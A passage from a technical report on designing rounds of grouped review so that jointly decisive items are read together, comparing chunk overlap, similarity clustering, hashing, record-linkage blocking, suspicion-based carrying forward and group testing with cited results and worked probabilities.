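Recent experiments have nevertheless found little benefit from overlap. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, compared chunks with and without overlap on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. The share of exactly correct answers changed by no more than 0.001. Amiri and Bocklitz (2025), in *Chunk Twice, Embed Once*, tested overlaps of up to 64 tokens on 952 questions about chemistry papers. The effect was mostly neutral or negative, with small gains in a few configurations at around 16 or 32 tokens. Overlap also enlarges the index. If each chunk shares a fraction r of its length with the next, the number of chunks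 grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r), or w/s, so an overlap of 20% adds a quarter to the index.

*Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) reports that overlap had an erratic effect on retrieval with chunks of 1,024 tokens. The average score was 81.92 without overlap, 70.79 with an overlap of 256 tokens and 80.78 with 512. Most of the drop at 256 came from one test, in which the system has to find a passkey hidden in a long text. The score on that test fell from 90.0 to 46.7, then rose to 94.0 at 512. More overlap never makes a short passkey more likely to be cut, so something other than split passages must explain the drop. The larger overlap also raised the running time from 43 to 80 minutes.

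Singh (2026), in *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did find an improvement, using four Indian government documents. With 256-token chunks, an overlap of 32 tokens raised the share of required evidence found in the top five chunks from about 0.87 to 0.90, while an overlap of 64 did less well. Yet even when a simple splitter used no overlap, over 98% of the required strings had at least 80% of their tokens in a single chunk, which Singh counted as present. Few strings were lost at boundaries, so the gain probably came mainly from better ranking of the chunks.

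These results are a reason to avoid routine overlap in search systems, but they're weak evidence about jointly decisive items. Amiri and Bocklitz link each question to one source paragraph, so overlap can help only by keeping that paragraph's evidence in one piece. Some of Singh's questions need two pieces of text, but the pieces count as found even if they are in different chunks. That is reasonable for retrieval, because the model receives all the chosen chunks in one prompt and can combine them. A reviewer who sees only one cluster can't combine two decisive items if a boundary separates them.

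*QESChunker* (2026) uses a more relevant measure, which is whether the system retrieves *all* the evidence for a question. Among methods with overlapping chunks, one that chose its chunks to cover likely evidence beat the best alternative in all ten comparisons, by 0.61 to 8.11 points. This suggests that where chunks overlap matters, but these comparisons don't measure the benefit of overlap itself.

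Overlap may hurt when a question needs several pieces of evidence. *RARE* (2026) tested collections in which many documents repeat each other. For financial documents, recall in the top ten results fell from 90.1% for questions that needed one piece of evidence to 8.5% for those that needed four, apparently because near-copies of the same facts crowded out the other evidence. The repetition was in the documents, but overlapping chunks also partly repeat each other and could have the same effect.

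*Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the pieces need to be together. A language model estimated how strongly a text supported a given answer, for questions that need two paragraphs. One question asks which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The paragraph about the film identifies Shirley Temple, and the paragraph about her gives the post. On average, the model gave a single necessary paragraph a probability of 0.103 and both together 0.560. In a separate comparison, a necessary paragraph beside an irrelevant one scored 0.127, so the extra length wasn't responsible for the increase. The model had an advantage over most reviewers because it was given the answer to check. The film and the actress have separate articles, so a modest overlap between neighbouring chunks of either article would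 not bring the two paragraphs together.

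## When does grouping by similarity beat grouping at random?

Software that groups texts by content might well put the article on *Kiss and Tell* with the one on Shirley Temple, since both mention her films. It would probably separate the camera entry from the door entry, because one is about faulty equipment and the other is about people coming and going. Grouping by similarity can therefore do much better or much worse than random grouping, depending on whether the items that matter together have similar content.

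### What a similarity round gains and loses

Semantic clustering starts with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so we can treat those texts as nearby points in space. An algorithm such as k-means then forms the groups. It picks 25 centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The groups usually differ in size, but the organisers can move items out of the larger groups until every group has 25 items.

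Twenty-five clusters of 25 contain 7,500 of the corpus's 195,000 pairs, however the organisers fill them. A pair's average chance of sharing a cluster is therefore always 1 in 26, so a similarity round can raise the chance for some pairs only by lowering it for others.

Grouping by similarity can help a lot. Suppose the decisive pair is two invoices that charge different customers for the same repair, and clustering puts such near-copies together 80% of the time. Random grouping takes 42 rounds to reach 80%. If clustering puts three similar items together half the time, random grouping takes 488 rounds to do the same.

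However, k-means groups the camera entry with flat batteries and broken lifts, and the door entry with deliveries and visitors. Running it again from different starting centres may move items near the edge of a group, but these two are always far apart. If their chance of sharing a cluster is 1 in 10,000 per run, they have a 0.8% chance of being grouped together at least once in 77 runs, compared with 95% for random shuffles.

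When items are grouped by similarity, anyone who wants to keep two of them apart can write them on different topics and check the result with the same embedding model. This doesn't work against a secret random shuffle, because they can't predict which items it will group together.

### Locality-sensitive hashing

Locality-sensitive hashing finds similar documents quickly. In lecture slides, Leskovec (2025) estimates that comparing all of the roughly 5 × 10^11 pairs in a million documents would take five days at a million pairs per second. Hashing avoids most of these comparisons by grouping the documents repeatedly, so it also shows how the benefit of repeated grouping depends on similarity.

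A common version breaks each document into short overlapping strings, called shingles. The two-letter shingles of "TORONTO", for example, are TO, OR, RO, ON, NT and TO again. The similarity s of two documents is the number of distinct shingles they share, divided by the number that appear in either.

The program puts all possible shingles in a random order and labels each document with whichever of its shingles comes first. Two documents get the same label with probability s, because the earliest shingle found in either document is equally likely to be any of their shingles, and the labels match only if both documents contain it.

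Each document gets r such labels, from r random orders, and two documents go into the same bucket only if all r labels match. This has probability s^r and corresponds to one round of similarity grouping. The program then repeats the process b times with fresh labels. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) derives the chance that the pair shares a bucket at least once in the same way as the coverage formula for random shuffles, with s^r in place of p:

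P(together at least once) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The table uses r = 3.

| Similarity of the pair | Chance per round | Coverage after 10 rounds | Rounds for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 74% | 23 |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 373 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| Any pair, random clusters of 25 | 3.8% | 32% | 77 |

Two drafts of one memo might have a similarity of 0.8, while the camera and door entries might share little beyond a date and have a similarity of 0.1. Hashing with r = 3 does better than random grouping for pairs with a similarity above 0.34, and worse for the rest.

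A larger r makes the difference sharper. In an example from *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023) with r = 10 and b = 1,200, a pair with similarity 0.6 shares a bucket at least once with probability 0.999, and a pair with similarity 0.3 does so with probability 0.007. This suits the search for near-duplicates, because the program can skip comparing dissimilar documents. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of hashing by default to narrow down the records that a language model then sorts into groups. But if the decisive items are dissimilar, they will almost certainly not share a bucket even once in 1,200 rounds.

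Lowering r makes dissimilar pairs more likely to share a bucket, but it also makes the buckets larger. With r = 1, two items with a similarity of 0.1 share a bucket in one round in ten. If most pairs in the corpus are about that similar, an item shares its bucket with about 62 others. With r = 3, it shares its bucket with less than one other item on average, and the organisers have to combine many small buckets to fill a cluster of 25. Combining them at random gives dissimilar pairs almost the same chance of sharing a cluster as an ordinary shuffle does. Similarity grouping therefore reduces that chance most in a corpus with many close resemblances, such as a log full of routine entries, where each kind of entry fills whole clusters.

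### Results from record linkage

Researchers in record linkage, who look for records of the same person or product, have measured how well similarity grouping works. They call the grouping step *blocking*. A program divides the records into blocks and compares only records in the same block. *A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (2019) defines two of the usual measures:

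pair completeness = true matches that share a block / all true matches

reduction ratio = 1 − comparisons within blocks / all possible comparisons

Pair completeness corresponds to coverage for decisive pairs. A later step can reject a false match but can't recover a pair that blocking separated, so *Towards Universal Dense Blocking for Entity Resolution* (2024) requires 90% pair completeness before comparing the number of false candidates each method produces.

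Random grouping is a baseline for both measures. It gives every pair the same chance of being grouped together, so its expected pair completeness is 1 minus its reduction ratio. In the running example, a random round has a reduction ratio of 96.2% and an expected pair completeness of 3.8%.

Steorts, Ventura and colleagues (2014), in *A Comparison of Blocking Methods for Record Linkage*, tested simple rules on 10,000 invented personal records, a tenth of which were duplicates with one error each. The last column below gives the pair completeness of random grouping at the same reduction ratio.

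| Records share a block if they agree on | Pair completeness | Reduction ratio | Random grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last name | 39.2% | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| Year of birth | 84.2% | 98.75% | 1.25% |
| Month of birth | 88.4% | 91.70% | 8.3% |
| Decade of birth | 93.2% | 87.76% | 12.2% |

Looser rules find more of the duplicates but leave more pairs to compare. Steorts and colleagues also turned the records into vectors of shingles and grouped them by k-means. With two-letter shingles, over 80% of duplicates stayed together however many blocks they used. Random grouping into 25 blocks would keep about 4% together. All these methods depend on how similar the duplicates are. In another file, where each duplicate had five errors, requiring either the first or the last name to match found 27% of the duplicates, compared with 99.2% in the original file.

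With better software and clean data, grouping by similarity can find almost every match. *BlockingPy* (Strojny and Beręsewicz, 2025) linked two files of about 25,000 fictitious people each by searching for each record's nearest neighbour. It found 997 of 1,000 sampled matches while avoiding 99.996% of the comparisons. Random grouping with so few comparisons would probably have found none of the 1,000.

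Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, tried to find which of 114,230 suppliers to the United States government belong to the same corporate family. Records from the same family often look nothing alike. For example, Blue Aerospace belongs to Heico, but the two names give no sign of it. Gupta tried seven blocking schemes, including one that used embeddings to select each name's 20 nearest neighbours.

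| Relation between the two names | True links found with embeddings | True links found by all seven schemes together |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 99.9% | 100% |
| Different, but with a distinctive word in common | 78.7% | 91.0% |
| No distinctive word in common | 2.9% | 6.8% |

Two of the schemes match on shared distinctive words, so they miss every link in the last row by definition. The others, which match on sound, spelling, address or meaning, each found less than 3% of those links. Clerical errors don't explain most of these failures. Gupta checked 794 dissimilar links against the lists of subsidiaries that companies file with the US financial regulator and confirmed 64% of them, compared with 0.16% when he used lists from the wrong companies.

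Finding even 2.9% of the dissimilar links is far better than chance, because the embedding scheme proposed only 0.027% of all possible pairs. Together, the seven schemes proposed about seven times as many pairs but found only 2.3 times as many of these links. Random selection would have needed about 440 million pairs to find as many, compared with 13 million for the seven schemes. So if reviewers can read only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, some similarity grouping is better than chance even for links that mostly look dissimilar. The running example is different because its corpus is small enough for a planned schedule to bring every pair together.

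Combining kinds of similarity can recover some of the missed pairs. Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis (2026) explain in *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* that a word search finds nothing in common between "PS5" and "PlayStation 5", while embeddings match the two but may also confuse a PlayStation 5 with a PlayStation 4. In tests on two shops' catalogues, with five candidates for each product, word search found 91.2% of true matches, embeddings 94.4%, and a combined ranking 95.2%. The improvement was small, and both methods still relied on some resemblance between the descriptions.

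### Mixing topics on purpose

If similarity grouping separates the camera and door entries, one alternative is to mix topics within each cluster. Suppose the 625 items fall into 25 topics of 25, and each cluster contains one randomly chosen item from every topic. If the two entries belong to different topics, the door entry is equally likely to be in any of the 25 clusters, so it joins the camera entry with probability 1/25.

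Mixing adds almost nothing to the 1/26 chance that random assignment already gives, because only 7,500 of the 195,000 pairs lie within a topic, and excluding them leaves little extra room for the others. On average, a random cluster of 25 contains items from about 16 topics, and 96% of the pairs it brings together are from different topics. Mixing reduces the number of rounds needed for 95% assurance from 77 to 74.

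Mixing helps larger sets more, provided that all their items are from different topics. The chance that k such items share a cluster is then exactly (1/25)^(k−1), a formula that is only approximate for a random split. Three items need 1,871 rounds for a 95% chance of sharing a cluster at least once, compared with 2,109 under a random split. But two items from the same topic can never share a cluster, so the organisers would have to be very confident that the decisive items come from different topics.

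### Dividing the rounds between similarity and chance

Organisers who don't know whether the decisive items are similar can use both methods. Suppose they have R rounds and spend g of them on similarity grouping. Let a be the chance that a similar pair shares a cluster in a similarity round, and assume that a dissimilar pair never does. If the rounds are independent and p is the chance of co-location in a random round, then

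P(similar pair covered) = 1 − (1 − a)^g × (1 − p)^(R−g)

P(dissimilar pair covered) = 1 − (1 − p)^(R−g)

The table shows the results for 20 rounds, with a = 1/2 and p = 1/26. In the last column, the pair is equally likely to be similar or dissimilar.

| Similarity rounds | Random rounds | Similar pair | Dissimilar pair | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 1 | 19 | 76% | 53% | 64% |
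| 4 | 16 | 97% | 47% | 72% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.9% | 32% | 66% |
| 20 | 0 | over 99.99% | 0% | 50% |

Four similarity rounds raise the coverage of similar pairs by 42 percentage points and lower that of dissimilar pairs by about 8. Further similarity rounds mostly repeat earlier pairings, and each one removes another chance for dissimilar items to be grouped together.

To find the best number of similarity rounds, let q be the probability that the decisive pair is similar. Comparing the chance of failure with g and g + 1 similarity rounds shows that the extra one is worthwhile as long as

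(1 − a)^g > p(1 − q) / [q(a − p)]

This condition doesn't depend on R. If the probability of a similar pair is 50%, four similarity rounds are best whether the organisers have 20 rounds or 200, so the share of similarity rounds should shrink as the plan grows. One similarity round is best if the probability is 10%, and seven are best if it is 90%. If the probability is below 1 in 13, the organisers should use only random rounds.

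An organiser who won't guess q and wants the best result in the worst case should also use only random rounds, because they give every pair the same 54% chance of being read together. For triples, similarity rounds are worthwhile even when the items are much less likely to be similar, because a random round brings a given triple together only once in 704 times. If clustering brings three similar items together a quarter of the time, a similarity round is the better choice whenever the probability that the three are similar exceeds 1 in 176.

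These figures assume that a similar pair has an independent chance of being grouped together in every similarity round. Clustering methods tend to miss the same pairs repeatedly, as the different sort keys did in Hernández and Stolfo's mailing-list experiments. Repeating one method therefore brings together fewer pairs than the formula gives, so it makes sense to use a different kind of similarity in each round.

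The hedge takes much less work with a planned schedule. If the organisers sort the items into 25 topics of 25, they can use the topics as the rows of the grid in the 26-round plan. In the first round, each topic is one cluster, so all its items meet. In the other 25 rounds, each cluster is a line that crosses every row exactly once, so it contains one item from each topic. Any two items from different topics meet exactly once in those 25 rounds.

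If the organisers place items at random within their rows and stop after 20 rounds, they cover every same-topic pair and 76% of the other pairs. The same plan without topics would cover 77% of all pairs, so starting with a similarity round lowers coverage of dissimilar pairs by less than one percentage point. The difference disappears after all 26 rounds, when the plan has covered every pair.

### Measuring interactions before forming groups

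In large-scale optimisation, researchers can use Omidvar and colleagues' differential grouping to measure which variables interact instead of guessing. If the function is x₁ × x₂, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the result by 0 when x₂ is 0 and by 1 when x₂ is 1, so the two variables belong in the same group. If the function is x₁ + x₂, the change is 1 in both cases, so they can go in separate groups.

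Ren, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Differential Grouping Algorithm for Large Scale Black-Box Optimization*, report that methods of this kind group variables much more accurately than random grouping does but need extra function evaluations. A thousand variables form 499,500 pairs, so even one evaluation per pair would use about a tenth of the 5 million evaluations allowed in the early random-grouping experiments.

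Later versions need fewer evaluations. *DG2* (Omidvar, Yang and Mei, 2017) reuses earlier evaluations, which saves up to half of the computation. Recursive differential grouping tests a whole set of variables at once. If the set interacts with the current group, the program splits it in half and tests each half, and so on until it finds the variables responsible. For n variables, the number of evaluations then grows roughly as n log n instead of n². Ren and colleagues still consider this too many when every evaluation is a long simulation. Zhong and Munetomo prefer random grouping when noise spoils the measurements, because it requires little knowledge of the function.

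Testing whole sets is no shortcut for documents, because a reviewer would have to read both sets together.

Some optimisers have instead grouped variables by correlation, which resembles grouping documents by topic. Ren and colleagues report that later work found the usual correlation coefficient doesn't properly capture nonlinear interactions. The coefficient would be zero for the two independent coins in the earlier synergy example, although the coins matter only together.

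### Grouping by role or missing complement

Organisers can also group items by the part they might play in a conclusion. For example, a language model could label each log entry "a safeguard stopped working", "somebody gained access" or neither. Suppose it puts 24 entries in the safeguard category and 48 in the access category. The organisers can split the safeguard entries into two groups of 12 and the access entries into four groups of 12, then combine each safeguard group with each access group to make eight clusters of 24. These clusters contain all 1,152 pairs of one safeguard entry and one access entry, and require less than a third as much reading as one ordinary round.

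In a more flexible version, the organisers ask what other fact would make an item important. A camera failure would matter if somebody entered while the camera was off, so they group it with entries that might show someone coming in. In Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's, one finding likewise matters because of another.

*Some Pairs Problems* (Ullman and Ullman, 2018) analyses how much a known pattern can reduce the work of grouping when only certain pairs have to meet. If those pairs follow no pattern, in the worst case no plan takes much less work than bringing every possible pair together or making a separate cluster for each pair that matters, whichever takes less. A pattern can make the task far easier, for example when the pairs that have to meet are strings of 0s and 1s that differ in exactly one digit.

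There are about a million binary strings of 20 digits, and bringing every pair together in clusters of 1,024 requires reading each string at least 1,025 times. But two strings that differ in only one digit must agree on either their first ten digits or their last ten. Two rounds are therefore enough to bring every such pair together, one that groups strings by their first ten digits and one that groups them by their last ten.

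Grouping by role depends on knowing such a pattern beforehand. Labels designed for a burglary case won't bring together two invoices that reveal a fraud. The model also has to recognise each item's role from that item alone. If it labels each item correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it labels both items in a pair correctly 81% of the time, and all the items in a set of four 66% of the time. Reusing the same labels would miss the same sets again, so this method also needs to be combined with some random or planned rounds.

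Sometimes the items don't contain the information needed to assign a role. For example, the supplier records of Heico and Blue Aerospace may not show that one owns the other, in which case more careful labeling by a model wouldn't reveal it. Gupta concludes that finding such links requires outside evidence, such as ownership filings, before choosing which records to compare.

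## Can suspicious items be carried forward to save rounds?

Grouping by role relies on what an item might mean before anyone has compared it with the others. After the first round, reviewers have read every item and may have marked some as odd. *Carrying forward* means using those marks to choose the next clusters, which none of the plans so far does. It saves rounds only if reviewers notice something about the decisive items, in which case it can replace hundreds of rounds with a handful.

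### Pooling the flagged items

The simplest procedure adds one cluster to an ordinary round:

1. Divide the corpus at random, and ask each reviewer to flag any item that deserves another look.
2. Collect the flagged items from all 25 clusters into one extra cluster, the pool.
3. Give the pool to another reviewer, who looks for connections within it.

Suppose reviewers flag 3% of harmless items, which puts about 19 of the 625 in the pool. Suppose the question depends on three items, and reviewers flag each with probability 0.6, independently of the others. All three then reach the pool with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, compared with 0.0014 for sharing a cluster in a random round. Random grouping would need 172 rounds to reach 21.6%, while the pool adds about 20 readings to the first round.

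In general, if reviewers flag a decisive item with probability h, all k items reach the pool with probability h^k.

| Chance of flagging each decisive item | Pair | Triple | Four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 21.6% | 13% |
| 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 3%, as for harmless items | 0.09% | 0.003% | 0.00008% |
| One random round, for comparison | 3.8% | 0.14% | 0.005% |

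When reviewers flag decisive items no more often than harmless ones, there is no gain. The pool is then a random cluster of about 19 items, and the chance that it contains a given triple is about 1 in 37,000.

The 60% figure is optimistic for jointly decisive evidence. If reviewers flag decisive items at 60% and harmless ones at 3%, a flag multiplies the odds that an item is decisive by 20, which means that decisive items must look much more suspicious than harmless ones. But the camera entry in the store-room example has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so a reviewer who flags only incriminating items has no reason to choose it over an entry about a broken lift. Asking reviewers which items *could* matter in combination with something else might raise h, but it would also raise the number of false flags.

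The pool also has to stay small enough to read, and with these rates it exceeds 25 items about one time in eight. The organisers could instead ask each reviewer to nominate exactly one item, which always gives a pool of 25. But for a decisive item to have a 60% chance of nomination, its reviewer would have to be 36 times as likely to choose it as each of its 24 neighbours, and a reviewer whose cluster contained two decisive items could nominate only one.

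Carrying suspicious items forward, unlike a secret random shuffle, lets anyone who can add items to the corpus flood the pool of candidates. A hundred entries written to look suspicious would leave about 120 candidates for 25 places. If the organisers filled those places at random, the probability that all three decisive items would get in is 0.0018, hardly better than in a random round.

Running several random rounds before pooling gives reviewers more chances to flag each item. If each reading independently has a 60% chance of flagging a decisive item, reviewers will flag all three decisive items at least once in three rounds with probability 0.82. They will also flag about 54 harmless items, so the pool no longer fits in one cluster. The organisers can split it into eight groups of at most eight items and review every combination of three groups together, which takes 56 clusters and about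 as much reading as two more rounds. Five rounds' worth of reading would then achieve as much as about 1,200 random rounds. This estimate is optimistic because a second reviewer will often overlook an item for the same reason as the first.

### Copying a flagged item into every cluster

If a reviewer flags the camera entry but nobody flags the door entry, pooling fails. The organisers can instead put a copy of the camera entry into each of the 25 clusters in the next round and deal out the other 624 items as usual. The camera entry is then read with every other item in a single round, which adds 24 readings.

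Copying works for a pair if reviewers flag either item. If each item has a 60% chance of being flagged, copying works with probability 1 − 0.4², or 84%, compared with 36% for pooling.

Copying flagged items into every cluster takes more rounds as the number of flagged items grows. With 20 in every cluster of 25, only five places remain, so the other 605 items need 121 clusters, or almost five ordinary rounds. Splitting the 20 into two batches of ten reduces this to 82 clusters, or 3.3 rounds, because each batch leaves 15 places per cluster for the other 615 items and needs only 41 clusters. Every flagged item is still read with every other item in the corpus.

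The same 82 clusters, taken from the 26-round planned schedule, would cover a given pair with probability 12.6%. If reviewers flag decisive items no more often than others, copying covers the pair with probability 10.5%, which is slightly worse because the ten copied items are repeatedly grouped together. For pairs, copying becomes better once reviewers flag decisive items more than about 4.3% of the time, only slightly more often than they flag other items.

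For triples, if the organisers copy one decisive item into every cluster, the other two must still meet by chance, which happens in 1 round in 26 instead of 1 in 704. If reviewers flag two of the three and the organisers copy both at the same time, the third is certain to share a cluster with them. If each decisive item has a 60% chance of being flagged, reviewers flag at least two 64.8% of the time, so copying all 20 flagged items at once, in 121 clusters, gives at least that chance of bringing the triple together. Random grouping would take 735 rounds to do the same.

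### When two of the three arouse suspicion together

Some items look harmless alone but odd when read with only some of the related items, as the camera failure and the guard's absence might. Suppose any two of the three store-room entries look suspicious together.

At least two of the three entries share a cluster in 11.3% of random rounds, so this takes about nine rounds on average. The organisers then copy that pair into every cluster, so all three entries share a cluster in the next round. The search takes about ten rounds on average, compared with 704 when the organisers wait for all three to share a cluster by chance. For a 95% chance of success, it takes 27 rounds instead of 2,109.

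(To keep the clusters at 25, the two copies leave 23 places for the other 623 items, which takes 28 clusters. This is the same 28 that appeared in the Schönheim bound for triples.)

When part of a set can arouse suspicion, larger sets are easier to find than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. At least two of four items meet in 21.5% of rounds, or more than once every five rounds on average. If any two of the four look odd together, and each added item makes them look odder, copying the first pair into the next round's clusters lets reviewers find the third and fourth items, usually in separate clusters. A final pool then brings all four together, after fewer than six rounds on average. A pair has no smaller part that could arouse suspicion, so finding it still takes 26 random rounds on average.

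These figures leave out false alarms, which are a bigger problem for pairs than for single items because each round contains 7,500 pairs. If 1 harmless pair in 1,000 looks suspicious, each random round produces seven or eight false leads, and following them up one at a time takes more than eight further rounds. The search for the triple then takes about 84 rounds on average. If 1 harmless pair in 100 looks suspicious, the average is about 750 rounds, which is longer than relying on random rounds alone. Following up six pairs together, by copying all 12 items into every cluster, takes 48 clusters, compared with 168 for following them up separately. This reduces the 750-round average to roughly 220.

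None of this helps with evidence like the three coins, where two of the three still reveal nothing about the answer.

### Sampling by accumulated suspicion

Pooling and copying treat a flag as all or nothing. A more gradual procedure keeps a score for each item and draws high-scoring items more often:

1. Run a few random rounds, and record how often reviewers read each item and how often they flagged it.
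2. Give each item a score of (flags + 1) / (readings + 2), so that no item's score ever falls to zero.
3. Fill new clusters by drawing items with chances proportional to their scores.
4. Keep a fixed share of later rounds purely random, and update the scores after every round.

Suppose that after some rounds, 22 of the 625 items have ten times the score of the others. Each of the 22 then has about a 27% chance of being in any cluster filled by score, and each of the others has about a 3% chance. Reading 25 such clusters takes as much work as an ordinary round. The table gives the approximate chance that a given triple appears together in at least one of the 25.

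| Decisive items with a high score | Chance that the triple shares a cluster |
|---|---|
| All three | 40% |
| Two | 5% |
| One | 0.6% |
| None | 0.07% |
| Ordinary random round | 0.14% |

If even one of the three items has a high score, the chance of reading them together rises about fourfold. But if reviewers have noticed none of the three, drawing by score halves the chance, because other items are drawn instead. Keeping half of all rounds random limits this loss. Items that are never flagged then need at most twice as many rounds to reach any given chance of being read together. For a pair at 95%, that means at most 154 rounds instead of 77.

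Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, tested a procedure of this kind, called TS-SetRank, on search results. For each query, a keyword search supplied 100 documents. A language model then read 100 batches of ten and marked the relevant documents in each. Huang and colleagues estimate how often the model marks a document as relevant, averaged over the batches in which it could appear, whereas an ordinary ranking assumes that a document is either relevant or not.

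TS-SetRank starts by drawing batches uniformly at random, then switches to Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance testing promising options with learning about uncertain ones. For each document, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true rate of relevance. The distribution narrows as the model judges the document more often. Before each batch, the program draws one random value from every document's distribution and selects the ten documents with the highest values. Documents that have often been judged relevant are usually selected, but a document with few readings has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high value too.

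The table shows scores after 100 batches on two collections of test queries. BRIGHT's queries need reasoning, and BEIR covers a wider range. The scores are NDCG@10, the measure Dedov used for ranking with blocks, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | BRIGHT | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0.235 | 0.357 |
| Heapify, a fixed sorting procedure | 0.256 | 0.408 |
| 100 uniform batches | 0.287 | 0.421 |
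| 75 uniform batches, then 25 by Thompson sampling | 0.294 | 0.429 |

Huang and colleagues report improvements over keyword search and Heapify of 15–25% on BRIGHT and 6–21% on BEIR. Uniform sampling alone achieved most of that improvement, and the adaptive phase added only about 2%. The adaptive phase helped more when fewer batches were available. After 50 batches on BEIR, the most adaptive versions scored 0.417, compared with 0.393 for uniform sampling.

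Skipping the uniform phase sometimes did harm. On a set of coding problems in BRIGHT, the fully adaptive version finished at 0.119 and uniform sampling at 0.164. On one set of theorem problems the scores were 0.086 and 0.127. The adaptive version may have settled too early on documents that had been lucky in their first few batches. It is also slower, since each batch depends on the previous answers, whereas a program can run all 100 uniform batches at once. (Huang and colleagues propose a variant that updates the scores less often, so that some adaptive batches can run together.)

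Huang and colleagues give an example close to the subject of this report. A model asked about the ecological role of sea otters in kelp forests might reject a passage saying that unchecked sea urchins devastate kelp, but the passage is clearly relevant beside another saying that otters control urchins. Yet TS-SetRank keeps a separate record for each document and treats its judgments as independent draws. Huang and colleagues say this is reasonable for BRIGHT and BEIR, but that more complex models are needed when relevance depends on prerequisite evidence, as in questions that link facts from several documents.

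An average score reveals little about such evidence. Suppose reviewers normally flag each item 3% of the time, but always flag both halves of a decisive pair when they see them together. Since the halves meet in 1 round in 26, each half's overall flagging rate is 6.7%. For a triple that looks suspicious only when complete, each item's rate rises from 3% to 3.1%. In ten rounds, reviewers would flag each half of the pair 0.7 times on average and each harmless item 0.3 times, a difference too small to pick out two items from 625. The organisers would learn more by recording which *other* items were in the cluster at each flag. If the camera entry gets a flag only when the guard's absence is beside it, that record identifies the pair.

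Tournaments are an even less suitable way to carry items forward. *TourRank* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ranks documents by a method modelled on the football World Cup. A language model picks the most relevant documents in each group, and only those advance to the next stage, earning a point each time. The program runs several tournaments and adds up the points, which makes the ranking less sensitive to a single bad judgment. With ten tournaments and GPT-3.5 Turbo, it beat the other methods that used the model without special training.

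Eliminating documents that are weak on their own makes sense for ranking. However, decisive items that start in different groups can be read together only if the model selects each one separately first. When half of the documents advance and the items in a decisive pair look average, both advance from the first stage only about a quarter of the time, and they must then land in the same group. Chen and colleagues spread documents over the groups according to their initial ranking and shuffle the order within each group, so further tournaments increase such a pair's chance of being read together less than full reshuffling would.

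### Group testing for hidden combinations

Mathematicians have studied a related problem in which nothing looks suspicious until a whole combination is present. A chemist has many compounds, a few of which react with each other, and wants to find those few by mixing selected compounds. The mixture reacts only if it contains a complete reacting combination.

In *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries*, Austhof, Reyzin and Tani (2025) trace the general problem to David Torney in 1999. Biologists call it group testing for complexes, and computer scientists call it learning a hidden hypergraph. A hypergraph is a network whose links can join more than two points. Here, the points are the items, each link is a jointly decisive set, and a test checks whether a chosen group of items contains at least one complete link.

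D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph*, consider t items with at most s hidden sets, each of at most ℓ items. They show that if each test can depend on earlier answers, about

s × ℓ × log₂ t

tests are enough to find every set when t is large, and that no method can do better by more than a vanishing fraction. For one triple among 625 items, the formula gives 3 × 9.3, or 28 tests, whereas random rounds take 704 rounds of 25 clusters on average before the triple even shares a cluster.

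The method works by repeated halving. Suppose the decisive triple is the camera entry (item 112), the guard's absence (say, item 300) and the door entry (item 480). In a slightly simplified version, the first test contains items 1 to 313. The answer is no because the door entry is missing, so the last item of the triple comes after 313. The second test contains items 1 to 469, and the answer is still no. The third contains items 1 to 547, and the answer is yes. Each test halves the remaining range, so at most ten tests identify item 480.

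The tester then includes item 480 in every test and searches for the next item in the same way, finding item 300 in at most nine tests. With both items in every test, the tester finds item 112 in at most nine more. The total is at most 28 tests.

However, the tests are very large for a reviewer. In this example, the smallest contains 77 items, and every test in the first search contains more than 300. Tests this large are typical of the field. The main algorithm of Austhof and colleagues begins by forming random bundles, and for a single hidden triple each bundle would contain about 496 of the 625 items (79%). Tests need to be this large because a test is most informative when yes and no are both reasonably likely. A random cluster of 25 items has only a 1 in 17,600 chance of containing a given triple, so the answer is almost always no and rules out very little.

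If clusters hold at most 25 items and reviewers say yes only when a complete triple is present, adapting to earlier answers does not help before the first yes. Every answer until then is no, so the organisers could have fixed the whole sequence of clusters in advance. To guarantee that the triple is read together, that sequence must be a covering design, which takes at least 18,200 clusters for triples. Pham and Ta (2026), in *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs*, mention an earlier construction in which every test has a prescribed number of items. Setting that number to 25 would not avoid this minimum, because every possible triple must still appear in some test.

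Halving becomes useful *after* a cluster has given a positive answer. A debate may end with a verdict that a cluster contains evidence of wrongdoing, or a model may give the cluster a high score, without either identifying the items responsible. A cluster of 25 contains 2,300 triples, but halving finds the decisive one in at most 15 tests, all of them small enough to read. For a pair, it takes at most ten. (A single wrong answer sends the search to the wrong half, so organisers with unreliable reviewers would need to repeat each test.)

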